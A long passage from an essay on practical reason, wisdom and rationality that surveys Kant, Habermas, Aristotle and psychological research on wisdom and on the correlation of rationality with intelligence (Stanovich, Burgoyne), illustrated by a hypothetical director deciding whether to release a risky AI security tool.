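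The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that even the principle of taking the means to one's ends, which Hume seems to leave to reason, can't stand alone. Suppose a man says he wants to save his tooth, knows that only a dentist can do it, and never goes. If his end is simply whatever he wants most, then he evidently wanted to avoid the dentist more, and he has made no mistake. Nobody could ever break the principle on that view, so it would give no guidance. To say that he should have gone, we need another principle that he should keep certain ends, which means that reason governs ends as well as means.

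Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* uses a similar difficulty to defend the other side. Finlay argues that if there is a genuine requirement to take the means to one's ends, people must be able to violate it, and we must be able to reasonably expect them to follow it. He finds no version that meets both conditions, so he doubts that the requirement exists. If he is right, Korsgaard can't use it to show that reason also sets ends, but the man with the toothache hasn't broken a rule of reason either.

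### Kant: reason sets a limit on every end

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant agreed that much practical reasoning is about means. He called an instruction such as "save, if you want to buy a house" a hypothetical imperative, because it presents an action only as good for some purpose. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person's purposes are.

Kant thought reason itself supplies an end. He argued that the things people want have only conditional worth, because they would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them, whereas people are ends in themselves. Each rational being necessarily regards its own existence this way, and every other rational being does so on the same grounds, so the value holds for all of them. He concluded that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means.

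Kant gives the example of a lying promise. A man who borrows money that he doesn't intend to repay is using the lender, who "cannot possibly assent" to the plan because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. By Hume's standard, the borrower may have made no mistake. Cleverness doesn't make up for such conduct either. Kant lists intelligence among the gifts that can become "extremely bad and mischievous", and says that only a good will is good without qualification.

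The weak point is the step from "I value my existence" to "I must value yours". Kant himself calls part of it a postulate and promises to defend it later in the book. The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that reason can move people only by connecting with a motive they already have, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains. Philippa Foot made the related point in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

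Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replied that objections about motivation can't settle the matter. If reason requires something of people, then anyone unmoved by the requirement is to that extent irrational. The dispute therefore depends on whether Kant has shown that such a requirement exists. Foot later gave up the premise behind her own objection, admitting in *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?* that she had assumed that reasons must rest on a person's desires.

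### Reasons that other people could accept

Much of the later debate uses terms from the German sociologist Max Weber, although he was describing how people act, not how they should. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he distinguished two kinds of rational action. In means-end rationality, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In value rationality, a person deliberately acts on a conviction whatever the consequences, as when a pacifist goes to prison rather than fight in a war he can't stop. Weber noted that the more absolute the conviction, the more irrational such conduct looks from the means-end point of view.

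A terrorist can be value-rational in Weber's sense, so value-rationality is a poor standard for judging people, and Weber didn't propose it as one. He thought people could use reason to work out what their deepest values commit them to, but not to choose between those values.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Weber had given up on reason too early. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) starts from conversations in which people try to reach an understanding and not just to get their way. Someone who says "you should have warned the patients" implies that she could defend the claim if anyone asked why. Habermas calls a claim rational if it can stand up to such criticism. He later extended this idea to norms, arguing that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where all of them can take part, anyone can question anything, and nobody faces threats.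 He argued that people can't consistently reject these rules, because anyone who argues against them is already relying on them.

But people can follow fair rules while they argue and then do as they like. A bigger problem is that no real discussion meets Habermas's conditions. Some of the people affected are infants or not yet born, and others will disagree however long they talk. So someone has to guess what everyone would have agreed to, and powerful people may guess in their own favour.

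The everyday word "reasonable" covers part of what Kant and Habermas had in mind. In a 1953 article, the philosopher W. M. Sibley distinguished it from "rational". If we know that people are rational, we know they will pursue their ends intelligently, but not what those ends are. If we know they are reasonable, we also know that they will consider how their actions affect others and act on principles they can discuss with those people. Reasonable people in this sense weigh other people's claims and the particulars of a situation as well as their own goals.

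John Rawls adopted the distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993). For him, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. They also accept that careful, honest people will disagree about religion and morality. A company in a strong bargaining position might make an offer that is perfectly rational but quite unreasonable. Rawls denied that anyone could derive reasonableness from rationality, so he can call the company unfair but, like Foot, can't accuse it of inconsistency. Critics also worry about who decides what is fair, since anyone who rejects the terms Rawls favours risks counting as unreasonable by definition.

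### How ordinary people tell the two apart

*Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people outside philosophy make this distinction, with participants in Canada, the United States and Pakistan. In one study, participants quickly wrote down three characteristics of people who behave rationally and three of people who behave reasonably. They listed thoughtfulness, calmness and intelligence for both, but more often described rational people as logical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. The researchers found a similar contrast in how writers use the two words in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

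Other participants predicted how people would play economic games. In the dictator game, one player has $10 and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7 and 20 percent more than a rational one, depending on the experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Here, 78 percent of participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 49 percent expected a rational person to.

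Participants distinguished being reasonable from being kind. If a player cooperated and the other betrayed him, they thought it reasonable, though not kind, for him to stop cooperating. They tended to prefer a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side.

In Pakistan, Grossmann and colleagues surveyed about 610 bankers, street merchants and villagers who live mostly by barter. The merchants and villagers clearly expected a reasonable person to give more in the dictator game than a rational person would. The difference was weaker among the bankers and could have been due to chance. Across the whole sample, more educated people distinguished less between the two standards.

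These results make it unlikely that philosophers invented the distinction, but they can't show whether an unreasonable person is making a mistake. The words also had only a small effect on participants' own behavior. Those who first recalled acting reasonably gave away an average of $4.28 of the $10, compared with $3.96 for those who recalled acting rationally.

A follow-up study, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025), asked 284 people in English-speaking countries whether they would rather have a rational or a reasonable person in each of eleven roles. They thought every role needed both qualities, but they preferred reasonable parents, school principals and colleagues, and rational army captains and chief executives of large companies. People may therefore look for rationality first in the head of an AI company, even though that person's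 decisions affect many people who have no say in them.

### Vervaeke: rationality as overcoming self-deception

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, returns to the idea that reason governs the self. The world contains far more information than any mind can check, so an intelligent creature has to ignore nearly all of it and pick out what matters. It does this with shortcuts, and without them it would never act. But the same shortcuts make it overlook things it needs to see, which Vervaeke calls self-deception.

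One of Vervaeke's examples is a pond where the area covered by lily pads doubles every day until they cover the whole surface on day 20. Many people say the pads covered half the pond on day 10, but the answer is day 19. The wrong answer comes suddenly and feels right, much as a real insight does, and Vervaeke thinks the same mental machinery produces both. He also describes an experiment in which researchers told people, at random, that they were good or bad at telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones. People went on believing the feedback even after the researchers revealed that it was meaningless.

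Vervaeke sees rationality as the learned ability to catch and correct such errors reliably, in every part of life. Expertise, by contrast, is limited to its own field, and a tennis player's trained reflexes may even get in her way at squash. To correct their errors, people have to examine how they reached a belief as well as what they believe, and those who care only about the conclusion have little motive to examine how they got there. Rationality therefore requires caring about truth. Vervaeke adds that people who see themselves more clearly often change their goals, so on his account reason affects which goals people have as well as how they pursue them.

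Caring about truth for its own sake may be a virtue that helps people to be rational rather than part of rationality itself, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rational belief. A bookmaker who cares only about money might set the most accurate odds in town by adjusting them to every piece of evidence. His beliefs about horses would be rational by the standard of probability theory. A devoted truth-seeker who has never heard of base rates may still misread a positive test, as the cardiologist did.

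Vervaeke could reply that the bookmaker is an expert but not a rational man, because he has no motive to examine the evidence carefully where accuracy earns him no money, as when he thinks about his own marriage. This is plausible, and psychologists could test it by checking whether people who value truth make fewer errors across unrelated parts of life. But it concerns only what makes people *reliably* rational. Vervaeke also needs an account of what makes a belief rational, because nobody can recognise self-deception without some idea of what the evidence supports. Moreover, someone who never deceived himself would have no self-deception to overcome, yet he would surely be rational. Vervaeke's account therefore better describes an intellectual virtue, close to what psychologists call thinking dispositions, than it defines rationality.

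### Should the developer release the system?

Suppose a company has built an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software. Criminals could also use it to find flaws to attack, and the safeguards against this have failed a test. The director thinks an immediate release has a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack on hospitals. She could remove the risk by waiting six months, but a competitor would take much of the market. She expects the company to make $100 million by releasing now and $60 million by waiting, and an attack would cost it $500 million. Customers have asked whether the safeguards work, and the sales team plans to say yes.

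If profit is her only goal and she values every dollar equally, then under expected utility theory she should release now and let the sales team lie. That is worth 100 − 0.02 × 500 = $90 million, compared with $60 million for waiting. Hume would not call this contrary to reason as long as her estimates are right. The theory doesn't specify whether she should also count the harm to patients, but if she did and valued it at $2 billion, releasing would be worth only $50 million and she should wait.

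Kant's ban on lying promises rules out this plan, because the customers can't agree to a deception they don't know about. But the ban allows her to **release now and tell the truth**, because customers who buy after the sales team admits that the safeguards failed haven't been deceived. A follower of Kant might still object on behalf of the hospitals, which are not party to the sale, but would need a further argument about when people may impose risks on others.

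Habermas would start with the hospitals, which would bear the risk without sharing the profit. It is hard to think of an argument that would persuade them to accept a risk that a six-month delay would remove. By his standard she should **wait, unless the hospitals freely agree to an earlier release**, perhaps in return for getting to use the system first to repair their own software.

The director could accept the 2 percent estimate under all three standards and still get three different answers. If the risk were above 8 percent, profit alone would favour waiting. But Kant would reject the lie however low the estimate, and the hospitals could object to a much smaller risk if nobody had asked them.

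## What is practical wisdom?

A director who accepted all three standards would still have to decide how much weight to give each in her case, with no agreed way to compare a lost market with a risk to patients. Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that such decisions call for practical wisdom, which he described as the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just one part of it, such as health.

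### Aristotle on wisdom and cleverness

Aristotle separated practical wisdom from mathematics because mathematicians study things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. Decisions concern things people can change, and making them well requires knowing particular facts. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. People learn such facts from experience, which is why Aristotle thought a young person could be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise.

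Aristotle also separated practical wisdom from craft. A potter who makes a crooked pot on purpose is a better potter than one who can't make a straight one. But Aristotle would say that a person who acts badly on purpose is less wise than one who does so by mistake. He concluded that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a skill.

Practical wisdom requires cleverness (in Greek, *deinotes*), the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, but a skilful crook can have that too. Aristotle thought cleverness admirable when the goal is noble and "mere smartness" when it is bad. The crook may deliberate correctly, in the sense that his plan gets him what he wanted, and still end up with something very bad for him. Cleverness is close to instrumental rationality, and to what Legg and Hutter call intelligence.

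Aristotle claims that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He argues that reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best. Someone who starts from a false view will go wrong however carefully he reasons, so practical wisdom requires a true one. Only good people can see what is best, because vice distorts a person's view of it. Pleasure and pain change people's opinions about what they should do, though not about the angles of a triangle. Aristotle also thinks goodness depends on practical wisdom. He compares a naturally brave person who lacks it to a strong man who can't see, and who falls harder because he is strong.

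The step about vice is open to doubt. A corrupt judge may know exactly which verdict is fair and sell the other one, so vice doesn't seem to have distorted his judgement of what is best. Aristotle could answer that the judge has only what he calls understanding, the ability to tell what people should do, whereas practical wisdom also involves commanding it. This saves the conclusion, but only by making good conduct part of what "practical wisdom" means. The claim that vice distorts judgement is more interesting, because it could turn out to be false. It is plausible as a tendency, since people who want another drink easily persuade themselves that it will do no harm, but a tendency wouldn't rule out a wise villain.

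Another objection is that if wisdom requires goodness and goodness requires wisdom, nobody could acquire either. Aristotle can reply that people start with cleverness and a good natural temperament, and then develop wisdom and goodness together. This reply works if wisdom and goodness come in degrees. But it fits badly with his claim that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues, since many people judge well in some parts of life and badly in others.

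### One trait or several?

The philosopher Christian B. Miller doubts that practical wisdom exists as a trait. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom*, he uses honesty as a case study to examine the many functions that followers of Aristotle have assigned to practical wisdom. They say a practically wise person chooses good ends, works out what those ends require in a particular case, finds the means to achieve them, notices what matters in a situation and settles conflicts between virtues, among other things.

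Suppose a patient asks her doctor whether an earlier scan would have saved her. The doctor has to notice that she is frightened, decide how far compassion should limit his honesty, and find the right words. Miller asks why a single trait should be responsible for all three tasks, when a doctor who sees the fear at once may still be poor at weighing his duties. He also asks how philosophers decide which tasks belong to practical wisdom, and what the virtue of honesty contributes if practical wisdom does them all. He takes seriously the possibility that "practical wisdom" is only a convenient label for a number of separate abilities.

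The psychologist Daniel Lapsley takes a similar view. He compares *phronesis* to the ether that physicists once believed light needed to travel through. If psychologists can explain good moral judgement with concepts they already have, such as metacognition, he sees no need for another.

Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson (2023), in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, compare two models that defenders of practical wisdom have proposed. Researchers at the Jubilee Centre (2023), which studies character at the University of Birmingham, give practical wisdom four functions: seeing what is morally relevant, deciding between conflicting virtues, keeping an overall picture of a good life in mind, and bringing emotions into line with judgement. Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers defend this model in *Phronesis as moral decathlon*. They compare practical wisdom to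 a decathlon, which consists of ten events but can be described in ways that the javelin or the high jump alone cannot.

The comparison doesn't remove Miller's doubt. A decathlon score is the sum of ten results, so athletes would have one even if good runners were no better than anyone else at throwing. It would be better evidence for a single trait if people who are quick to see what is morally relevant also tended to weigh it well and control their emotions. Even that might not be conclusive, as the dispute over g shows.

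Maria Silvia Vaccarezza, Mario De Caro and their colleagues defend the other model, which they call the Aretai model. They hold that practical wisdom is the *only* moral virtue, and that courage, for example, is the name people give to practical wisdom in the face of danger. They readily accept that this leaves nothing to honesty beyond practical wisdom. They regard practical wisdom as a kind of expertise, like a wine critic's, which depends on a trained palate but also involves judging whether the wine is good. They allow that people can have it in some areas of life and not in others, which avoids Aristotle's all-or-nothing claim.

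Miller has replied that this still doesn't explain why one trait would do so many jobs. De Caro and his colleagues answer that wisdom is about what people *should* do, so no list of psychological abilities could replace it. They may be right about the concept, but whether the abilities go together in real people is a question of fact, and it matters to anyone choosing a leader. If a single trait does all these jobs, a candidate who quickly sees what matters in a situation will probably weigh it well too. Otherwise, an employer who has seen only the first ability knows little about the second.

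### How psychologists define wisdom

Psychologists began studying wisdom seriously around 1980 and have defined it in many ways. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) reviews the main definitions, including these four.

| Model | What counts as wisdom | Where concern for others comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin model (Paul Baltes and colleagues) | Expert knowledge about the important and difficult matters of life | Wise people know about virtue and the common good, but raters don't score compassion |
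| Balance theory (Robert Sternberg) | Balancing one's own interests, other people's and those of the wider world, over the short and long term | Wise people must aim at a common good |
| Three-dimensional model (Monika Ardelt) | A personality that combines a desire to understand life, a habit of looking at things from several sides, and compassion | Compassion is one of the three dimensions |
| Common Wisdom Model (Igor Grossmann and colleagues) | Perspectival metacognition guided by moral aims | Moral aims are one of the two components |

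The Common Wisdom Model came out of a meeting of wisdom researchers in Toronto in 2019. Its moral aims are to balance one's own interests with other people's, pursue the truth and keep in mind people's shared humanity. *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) reports complaints that this part of the model is vague, and adds that Grossmann himself has called it "underspecified".

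The definitions lead to very different tests. In the Berlin test, people think aloud about problems such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home at once. Trained raters score their answers for knowledge of relevant facts and strategies, and for awareness of context, differences in values, and uncertainty. Ardelt uses a 39-item questionnaire, in which disagreeing that "ignorance is bliss", for instance, counts as a sign of wisdom. Questionnaires are a flawed measure because wise people may be more aware of their faults and so rate themselves lower.

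Scores on different wisdom tests seldom correlate above 0.30. In one study that Glück and Weststrate describe, the Berlin test and Ardelt's questionnaire correlated at 0.25, so they shared only about 6 percent of their variation. Ardelt's questionnaire correlated at only 0.26 with another questionnaire, so the difference between interviews and questionnaires doesn't explain the low correlation. Measurement error is unlikely to explain it either. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for error would raise the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.31.

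In the same study, participants also talked about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their own lives, and raters scored the transcripts by the criteria of four models, including the Berlin model and Ardelt's. These scores correlated much more strongly, at about 0.70 to 0.80. Glück and Weststrate conclude that the models describe parts of the same thing and that the low correlations come mostly from the tests.

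They may be right, but the raters all read the same stories, and a thoughtful, well-told story might score highly on almost any criteria. Untrained students who relied on their own ideas of wisdom also gave ratings that correlated above 0.60 with the others, which fits either explanation. For now, a finding about "wise people" may apply only to people who do well on the test the researchers used.

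### Whom do people judge wise?

Researchers have no outside standard for deciding who is wise, so some study whom ordinary people consider wise. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, surveyed about 2,650 people, from university students in Canada to Meitei speakers in India. Most participants considered ten figures: themselves and nine others, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 75-year-old and a 12-year-old. Each participant compared one figure, chosen at random, with all the rest. In each comparison, they imagined both people facing a hard choice with no clear right answer, and judged which one was more likely to show each of 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings. They also rated how wise each figure was.

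Rudnev and colleagues found that the answers varied along two dimensions, which they called reflective orientation and socio-emotional awareness. The first includes thinking logically, thinking before acting, controlling one's emotions and using past experience. The second includes caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. Perspectival metacognition seems to fall under both, since it involves careful thought as well as humility and attention to other people's views.

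Wisdom ratings correlated at 0.47 with reflective orientation but at only 0.23 with socio-emotional awareness. Figures who seemed high on one dimension usually seemed high on the other too, so the researchers also examined the effect of each while holding the other constant. Among figures who seemed equally reflective, participants generally rated the more socio-emotionally aware slightly less wise. For example, they saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more aware of others, but they rated the scientist wiser. Among the most reflective figures, however, participants rated the more aware ones wiser, and they gave the highest ratings only to people who seemed high on both dimensions.

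Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives indiscriminately or follows every emotion, but not consider that person wise. The second dimension is a poor measure of moral character because it mixes care for others with attention to one's own feelings and bodily signals, so this doesn't mean that people think goodness is unimportant to wisdom.

The researchers had expected large differences between cultures, but the same two dimensions appeared in all eight regions they compared. People in different regions agreed almost perfectly about which figures were reflective and somewhat less about which were socio-emotionally aware. Ratings on the two dimensions were strongly correlated in India (0.88) and China (0.84), but much less so in Morocco (0.33). The lower wisdom ratings for socio-emotional awareness appeared in five regions, but not clearly in North America, South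 America or Morocco.

The samples didn't represent whole populations, and in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru they consisted of university students. The researchers also took most of the 19 characteristics from existing theories, especially the Common Wisdom Model, so participants couldn't mention anything the theorists had overlooked.

### Could a selfish person be wise?

Until researchers settle whether wisdom requires concern for others, they can't say whether intelligent people are wiser, or whether wisdom is a good enough reason to trust someone with power.

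Some of Aristotle's contemporaries thought that wise people look after their own interests and that politicians are busybodies. He replied that a person's own good perhaps can't exist without a household and a form of government. But a selfish man can enjoy good government that his public-spirited neighbours maintain, so Aristotle's reply doesn't show that he has to be public-spirited himself.

Glück and Weststrate count concern for others as part of wisdom because they think we wouldn't call someone wise who knew a great deal about life but cared little about other people. This may be how most people use the word, but it doesn't show that selfish people judge badly. Glück and Weststrate also make the testable claim that, in a heated conflict, people who lack concern for others tend to see only their own side and fail to use what they know. If so, selfishness usually makes judgement worse,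 much as Aristotle thought vice did. It might not do so in someone who stays calm and studies everyone's interests because the information is useful.

*A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) raises this possibility as an objection to the Common Wisdom Model. If perspectival metacognition and moral aims are separate, some people will have plenty of the first and little of the second, and they will be Machiavellian manipulators. Lees and Young also complain that the presentation of the model never makes clear how the two are related. In some passages moral aims motivate people to use perspectival metacognition, while in others people need the metacognition before they can act on moral aims. If moral aims provide the motive, skilled manipulators should be rare. The reply defending the model, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, discusses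 the relationship and keeps both components.

More recently, Grossmann and Weststrate's *Navigating the Unknown* describes a shift in wisdom research from studying rare wise individuals and desirable outcomes to studying the mental processes behind sound judgement. These processes are easier to measure than goodness, but a manipulator can use them too.

Suppose the director deciding whether to release her company's AI system is a manipulator of this kind. She admits that her estimate of the risk may be wrong, asks the hospitals what worries them and thinks through how a dispute with them might develop. Then she uses what she learns to write an announcement that will keep them quiet until the launch. She has done nearly everything that perspectival metacognition involves, but she hasn't given the hospitals' interests any weight of their own. Aristotle would call her clever, and Sternberg would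 deny that she is wise because she isn't aiming at a common good. Hume and Kant would disagree about whether her selfish aim is also a mistake of reason, and no psychological test can settle that question. But the hospitals would be safer with a director who was just as selfish and less perceptive, so her skill at seeing their point of view gives them no reason to trust her unless they also know what she wants.

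## Do intelligent people think more rationally?

Unlike the selfish director, who pursues her aim competently, some highly intelligent people have decent aims but reason badly about them. To find out how common this is, psychologists give the same people both intelligence tests and reasoning problems like Linda's. Intelligent people reason better on average, but how much better depends on the kind of reasoning and how researchers measure it.

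### Stanovich's model

Keith Stanovich's explanation of why clever people can be irrational builds on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 processes run automatically when triggered, as when a reader recognises a familiar word, while Type 2 processes are deliberate. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview in the Beautiful Minds newsletter, Stanovich says that Type 2 thinking is usually slower, but that its defining feature is cognitive decoupling, the ability to imagine a situation without confusing it with the real one. A chess player does this when she works out what would happen if she moved her queen.

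Stanovich then divides deliberate thinking into two parts, the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind provides the capacity to sustain an imagined situation, and he conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure this capacity. The reflective mind governs when a person uses it, and consists of her goals and thinking dispositions, such as how readily she questions her first answer. She also needs what Stanovich calls mindware, the rules and strategies she has learned, including probability theory. He took the word from the cognitive scientist David Perkins, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*.

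A problem from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test shows where errors can arise. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people automatically think of 10 cents. A reflective person checks this and finds that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. She has to set that answer aside and keep both conditions in mind while she looks for another, which takes algorithmic capacity. She also needs simple algebra. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

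She could fail to check, lose track halfway, or not know how to set up the sum. People get other problems wrong because of contaminated mindware, Stanovich's term for things they have learned that make their reasoning worse, such as astrology.

According to Stanovich and West, Frederick found in 2005 that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents. These students can do the arithmetic, so most presumably didn't check their answer. Intelligence tests are unlikely to reveal this failure to check, because their questions seldom have a tempting wrong answer.

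Automatic thinking can produce correct answers without deliberate thinking having to correct it. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2018 that people with greater cognitive ability also gave more accurate *first* answers to reasoning problems. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, suggest that practice may have made the right method automatic for these people. Stanovich accepts that this happens, and adds that the vast majority of automatic responses are rational anyway.

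His model implies that intelligent people should reason better than others, because they can resist a tempting answer for longer and have probably picked up more mindware. But the correlation should be imperfect, because intelligence tests don't measure dispositions. Almost any correlation between 0 and 1 would fit both predictions, so a moderate one is weak evidence for the model. It would be stronger evidence if dispositions predicted rational thinking among equally intelligent people.

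### A test of rational thinking

In 2016 Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a prototype of the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. The full test takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests, which the blog Scattered Thoughts lists in its notes on the book. Two cover probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Ten test whether people avoid errors such as the bat-and-ball mistake, overconfidence and impatience about money. Four test useful knowledge, for example about personal finance and common risks, and four measure contaminated mindware such as superstition. The CART also includes four questionnaires about thinking dispositions, which don't count towards the total score.

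The subtests differ widely in how closely they follow intelligence. Stanovich gave the correlations below in an interview, Hale (2016), *Rationality Quotient*.

| What the subtest measures | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, reflection over intuition, financial literacy | about 0.50 or higher | 25% or more |
| Avoiding overconfidence | 0.38 | 14% |
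| Evaluating arguments without myside bias | 0.38 | 14% |
| Avoiding conspiracy beliefs | 0.34 | 12% |
| Avoiding framing effects | 0.28 | 8% |
| Judging the expected value of gambles | 0.21 | 4% |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.06 | less than 1% |

An intelligent person is therefore a good deal more likely than average to notice a base rate, but hardly more likely to wait for a larger payment. The figure for myside bias calls for caution, because Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that this bias is "totally uncorrelated with intelligence". Measurement noise may also explain some of the low figures, since Stanovich says in Visser (2016), *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, that four of the 20 subtests had reliabilities below 0.60.

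Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. The CART scores zero belief in conspiracies as ideal, which Stanovich now thinks was a mistake. People in large organisations sometimes collude in secret, so a rational person should have some suspicions.

### Ritchie's objection

Stanovich and colleagues also compared total CART scores with scores on a short test of analogies, antonyms and word knowledge. The correlation was 0.695, much higher than for most of the subtests. In his review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) argued that this result undermined a blurb on the book's cover, which said that the book challenged the "citadel" of intelligence testing. The short test explained nearly half the variance in CART scores, and he expected a fuller intelligence test to explain even more.

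Ritchie also wanted evidence of incremental validity, meaning that the new test predicts something important that an intelligence test doesn't. Without it, psychologists may be giving an old trait a new name. He was baffled that the book's preface set this issue aside.

Stanovich had explained the decision to Visser the year before. He said that he and his colleagues wanted to measure rational thinking for its own sake, not to improve on intelligence tests. He compared it to driving. If braking well, cornering well and knowing the rules of the road all prevent accidents, they are all part of driving skill, whether or not the same people are good at all of them. According to Scattered Thoughts, the book also points out that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet psychologists still find it useful to identify intelligent people who read badly as dyslexic.

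In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich says he even regrets calculating a total score, because it wrongly suggested that rationality is a single trait like g. He now compares rationality to life stress. Divorce and illness both add to a person's stress, but nobody expects people who get divorced to also fall ill.

The low correlations that Stanovich emphasises and the high one that Ritchie emphasises can come from the same data. If all the subtests count equally, then

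correlation of the total = k × a ÷ √(k + k(k − 1) × b)

where k is the number of subtests, a is their average correlation with intelligence and b is their average correlation with one another. Suppose 20 subtests correlate at 0.36 with intelligence and at 0.24 with one another. Their total will correlate with intelligence at 7.2 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.68. A typical subtest would then share 13 percent of its variance with intelligence, while the total would share about 47 percent. Adding up the scores averages out much of what is peculiar to each subtest, including noise, and keeps what the subtests have in common.

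Correcting for measurement error raises the figure again. Visser's interview reports a reliability of 0.86 for the total CART score. If the word test had a reliability of 0.85, the correlation of 0.695 would become about 0.81, and the shared variance about 66 percent. But this reliability reflects how strongly the subtests correlate with one another, and if Stanovich is right, those correlations are limited partly because the subtests measure different skills. The formula treats those differences as measurement error, so it may correct too much. However, a short form of the CART correlated with cognitive ability at only 0.50. The researchers gave it to 372 university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to lower correlations.

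Ritchie's figure is the better guide to how rational someone is overall, though the individual correlations are more useful for judging a particular weakness such as overconfidence. Stanovich can reasonably study rationality for its own sake, but an employer who already has a candidate's intelligence score needs to know what the CART would add, which his answer doesn't address.

### Burgoyne's study of 331 people

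Burgoyne and colleagues asked whether intelligence and rationality are the same trait once measurement error is accounted for. Their 331 participants were aged 18 to 35, and about half had been to college. Each took four tests of rationality and ten tests of cognitive ability, which covered fluid intelligence, working memory and control of attention.

| Rationality task | What participants did | Average result | Reliability |
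|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction problems | Judged which of two statements was more likely, as with Linda | 2.3 out of 7 right | 0.69 |
| Stereotype problems | Guessed which group a person came from when a description pointed one way and the base rate the other | 37% right | 0.46 |
| Card problems | Chose which two of four cards could show that a rule was false | 0.7 out of 10 right | 0.66 |
| Diagnostic problems | Estimated probabilities from a base rate and a test result | 41 points away from the right answer | 0.44 |

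In one card problem, people see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly choose the A, but many also choose the 4, which can't disprove the rule whatever is on its back. The other card to turn over is the 7, because an A on its back would break the rule.

Oddly, people who did better on the intelligence tests and the other rationality tasks gave answers further from the correct one on the diagnostic problems. Stanovich and West had seen the same pattern in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues dropped the task because including it would have made the results hard to interpret. They suspect that its wording was confusing, since some questions left out the false-positive rate. This is plausible, because in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic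 Judgment Bias* (2023), more reflective people made smaller errors on base-rate problems than less reflective people, although their errors tended to go in one direction.

With the three remaining tasks, the latent correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54, so the two shared 29 percent of their variance. A statistical model that treated them as one trait, by fixing this correlation at 1, fit the scores significantly worse than the model that estimated it (p < 0.001).

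Burgoyne and colleagues then checked whether the rationality tasks had anything in common besides g. They fitted a model with a general factor behind all 13 tasks and a separate factor behind the three rationality tasks. The separate factor still correlated with all three after they took g into account, though less strongly. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for the conjunction problems, from 0.57 to 0.48 for the stereotype problems, and from 0.33 to 0.27 for the cards. Performance on these tasks therefore depended on something they shared, as well as on g and skills specific to each task.

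This factor may not deserve the name "rationality". It accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the conjunction problems but only 11 percent in the card problems, and Burgoyne and colleagues say that it mainly reflects probabilistic reasoning. It may be even narrower, largely an ability to resist stereotypes, because problems like Linda's and the stereotype problems both include a vivid description of someone that can mislead people. The card problems might have settled this, but they were so hard that most people scored close to zero, which left little variation to analyse.

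Even the official answers to the stereotype problems are debatable. One problem describes Kurt, who wears Armani suits to his job on Wall Street, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. Farmhouse residents outnumber condo residents in the sample by about 332 to 1, so the official answer is a farmhouse. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit someone from a condo as someone from a farmhouse, the odds are almost even, and some participants marked as irrational may have been reasoning well.

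Poor measures are a wider problem in this field. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies that measured 41 biases and concluded that some of the biases still lack reliable tests. But the estimate of 0.54 does agree with others. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that his group's latent correlations between cognitive ability and small sets of probability problems were about 0.50 to 0.60. A correlation a little above 0.5 is a reasonable estimate for this part of rationality, but neither group's figure would necessarily hold for overconfidence or patience.

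### Is the "0.3" a correlation?

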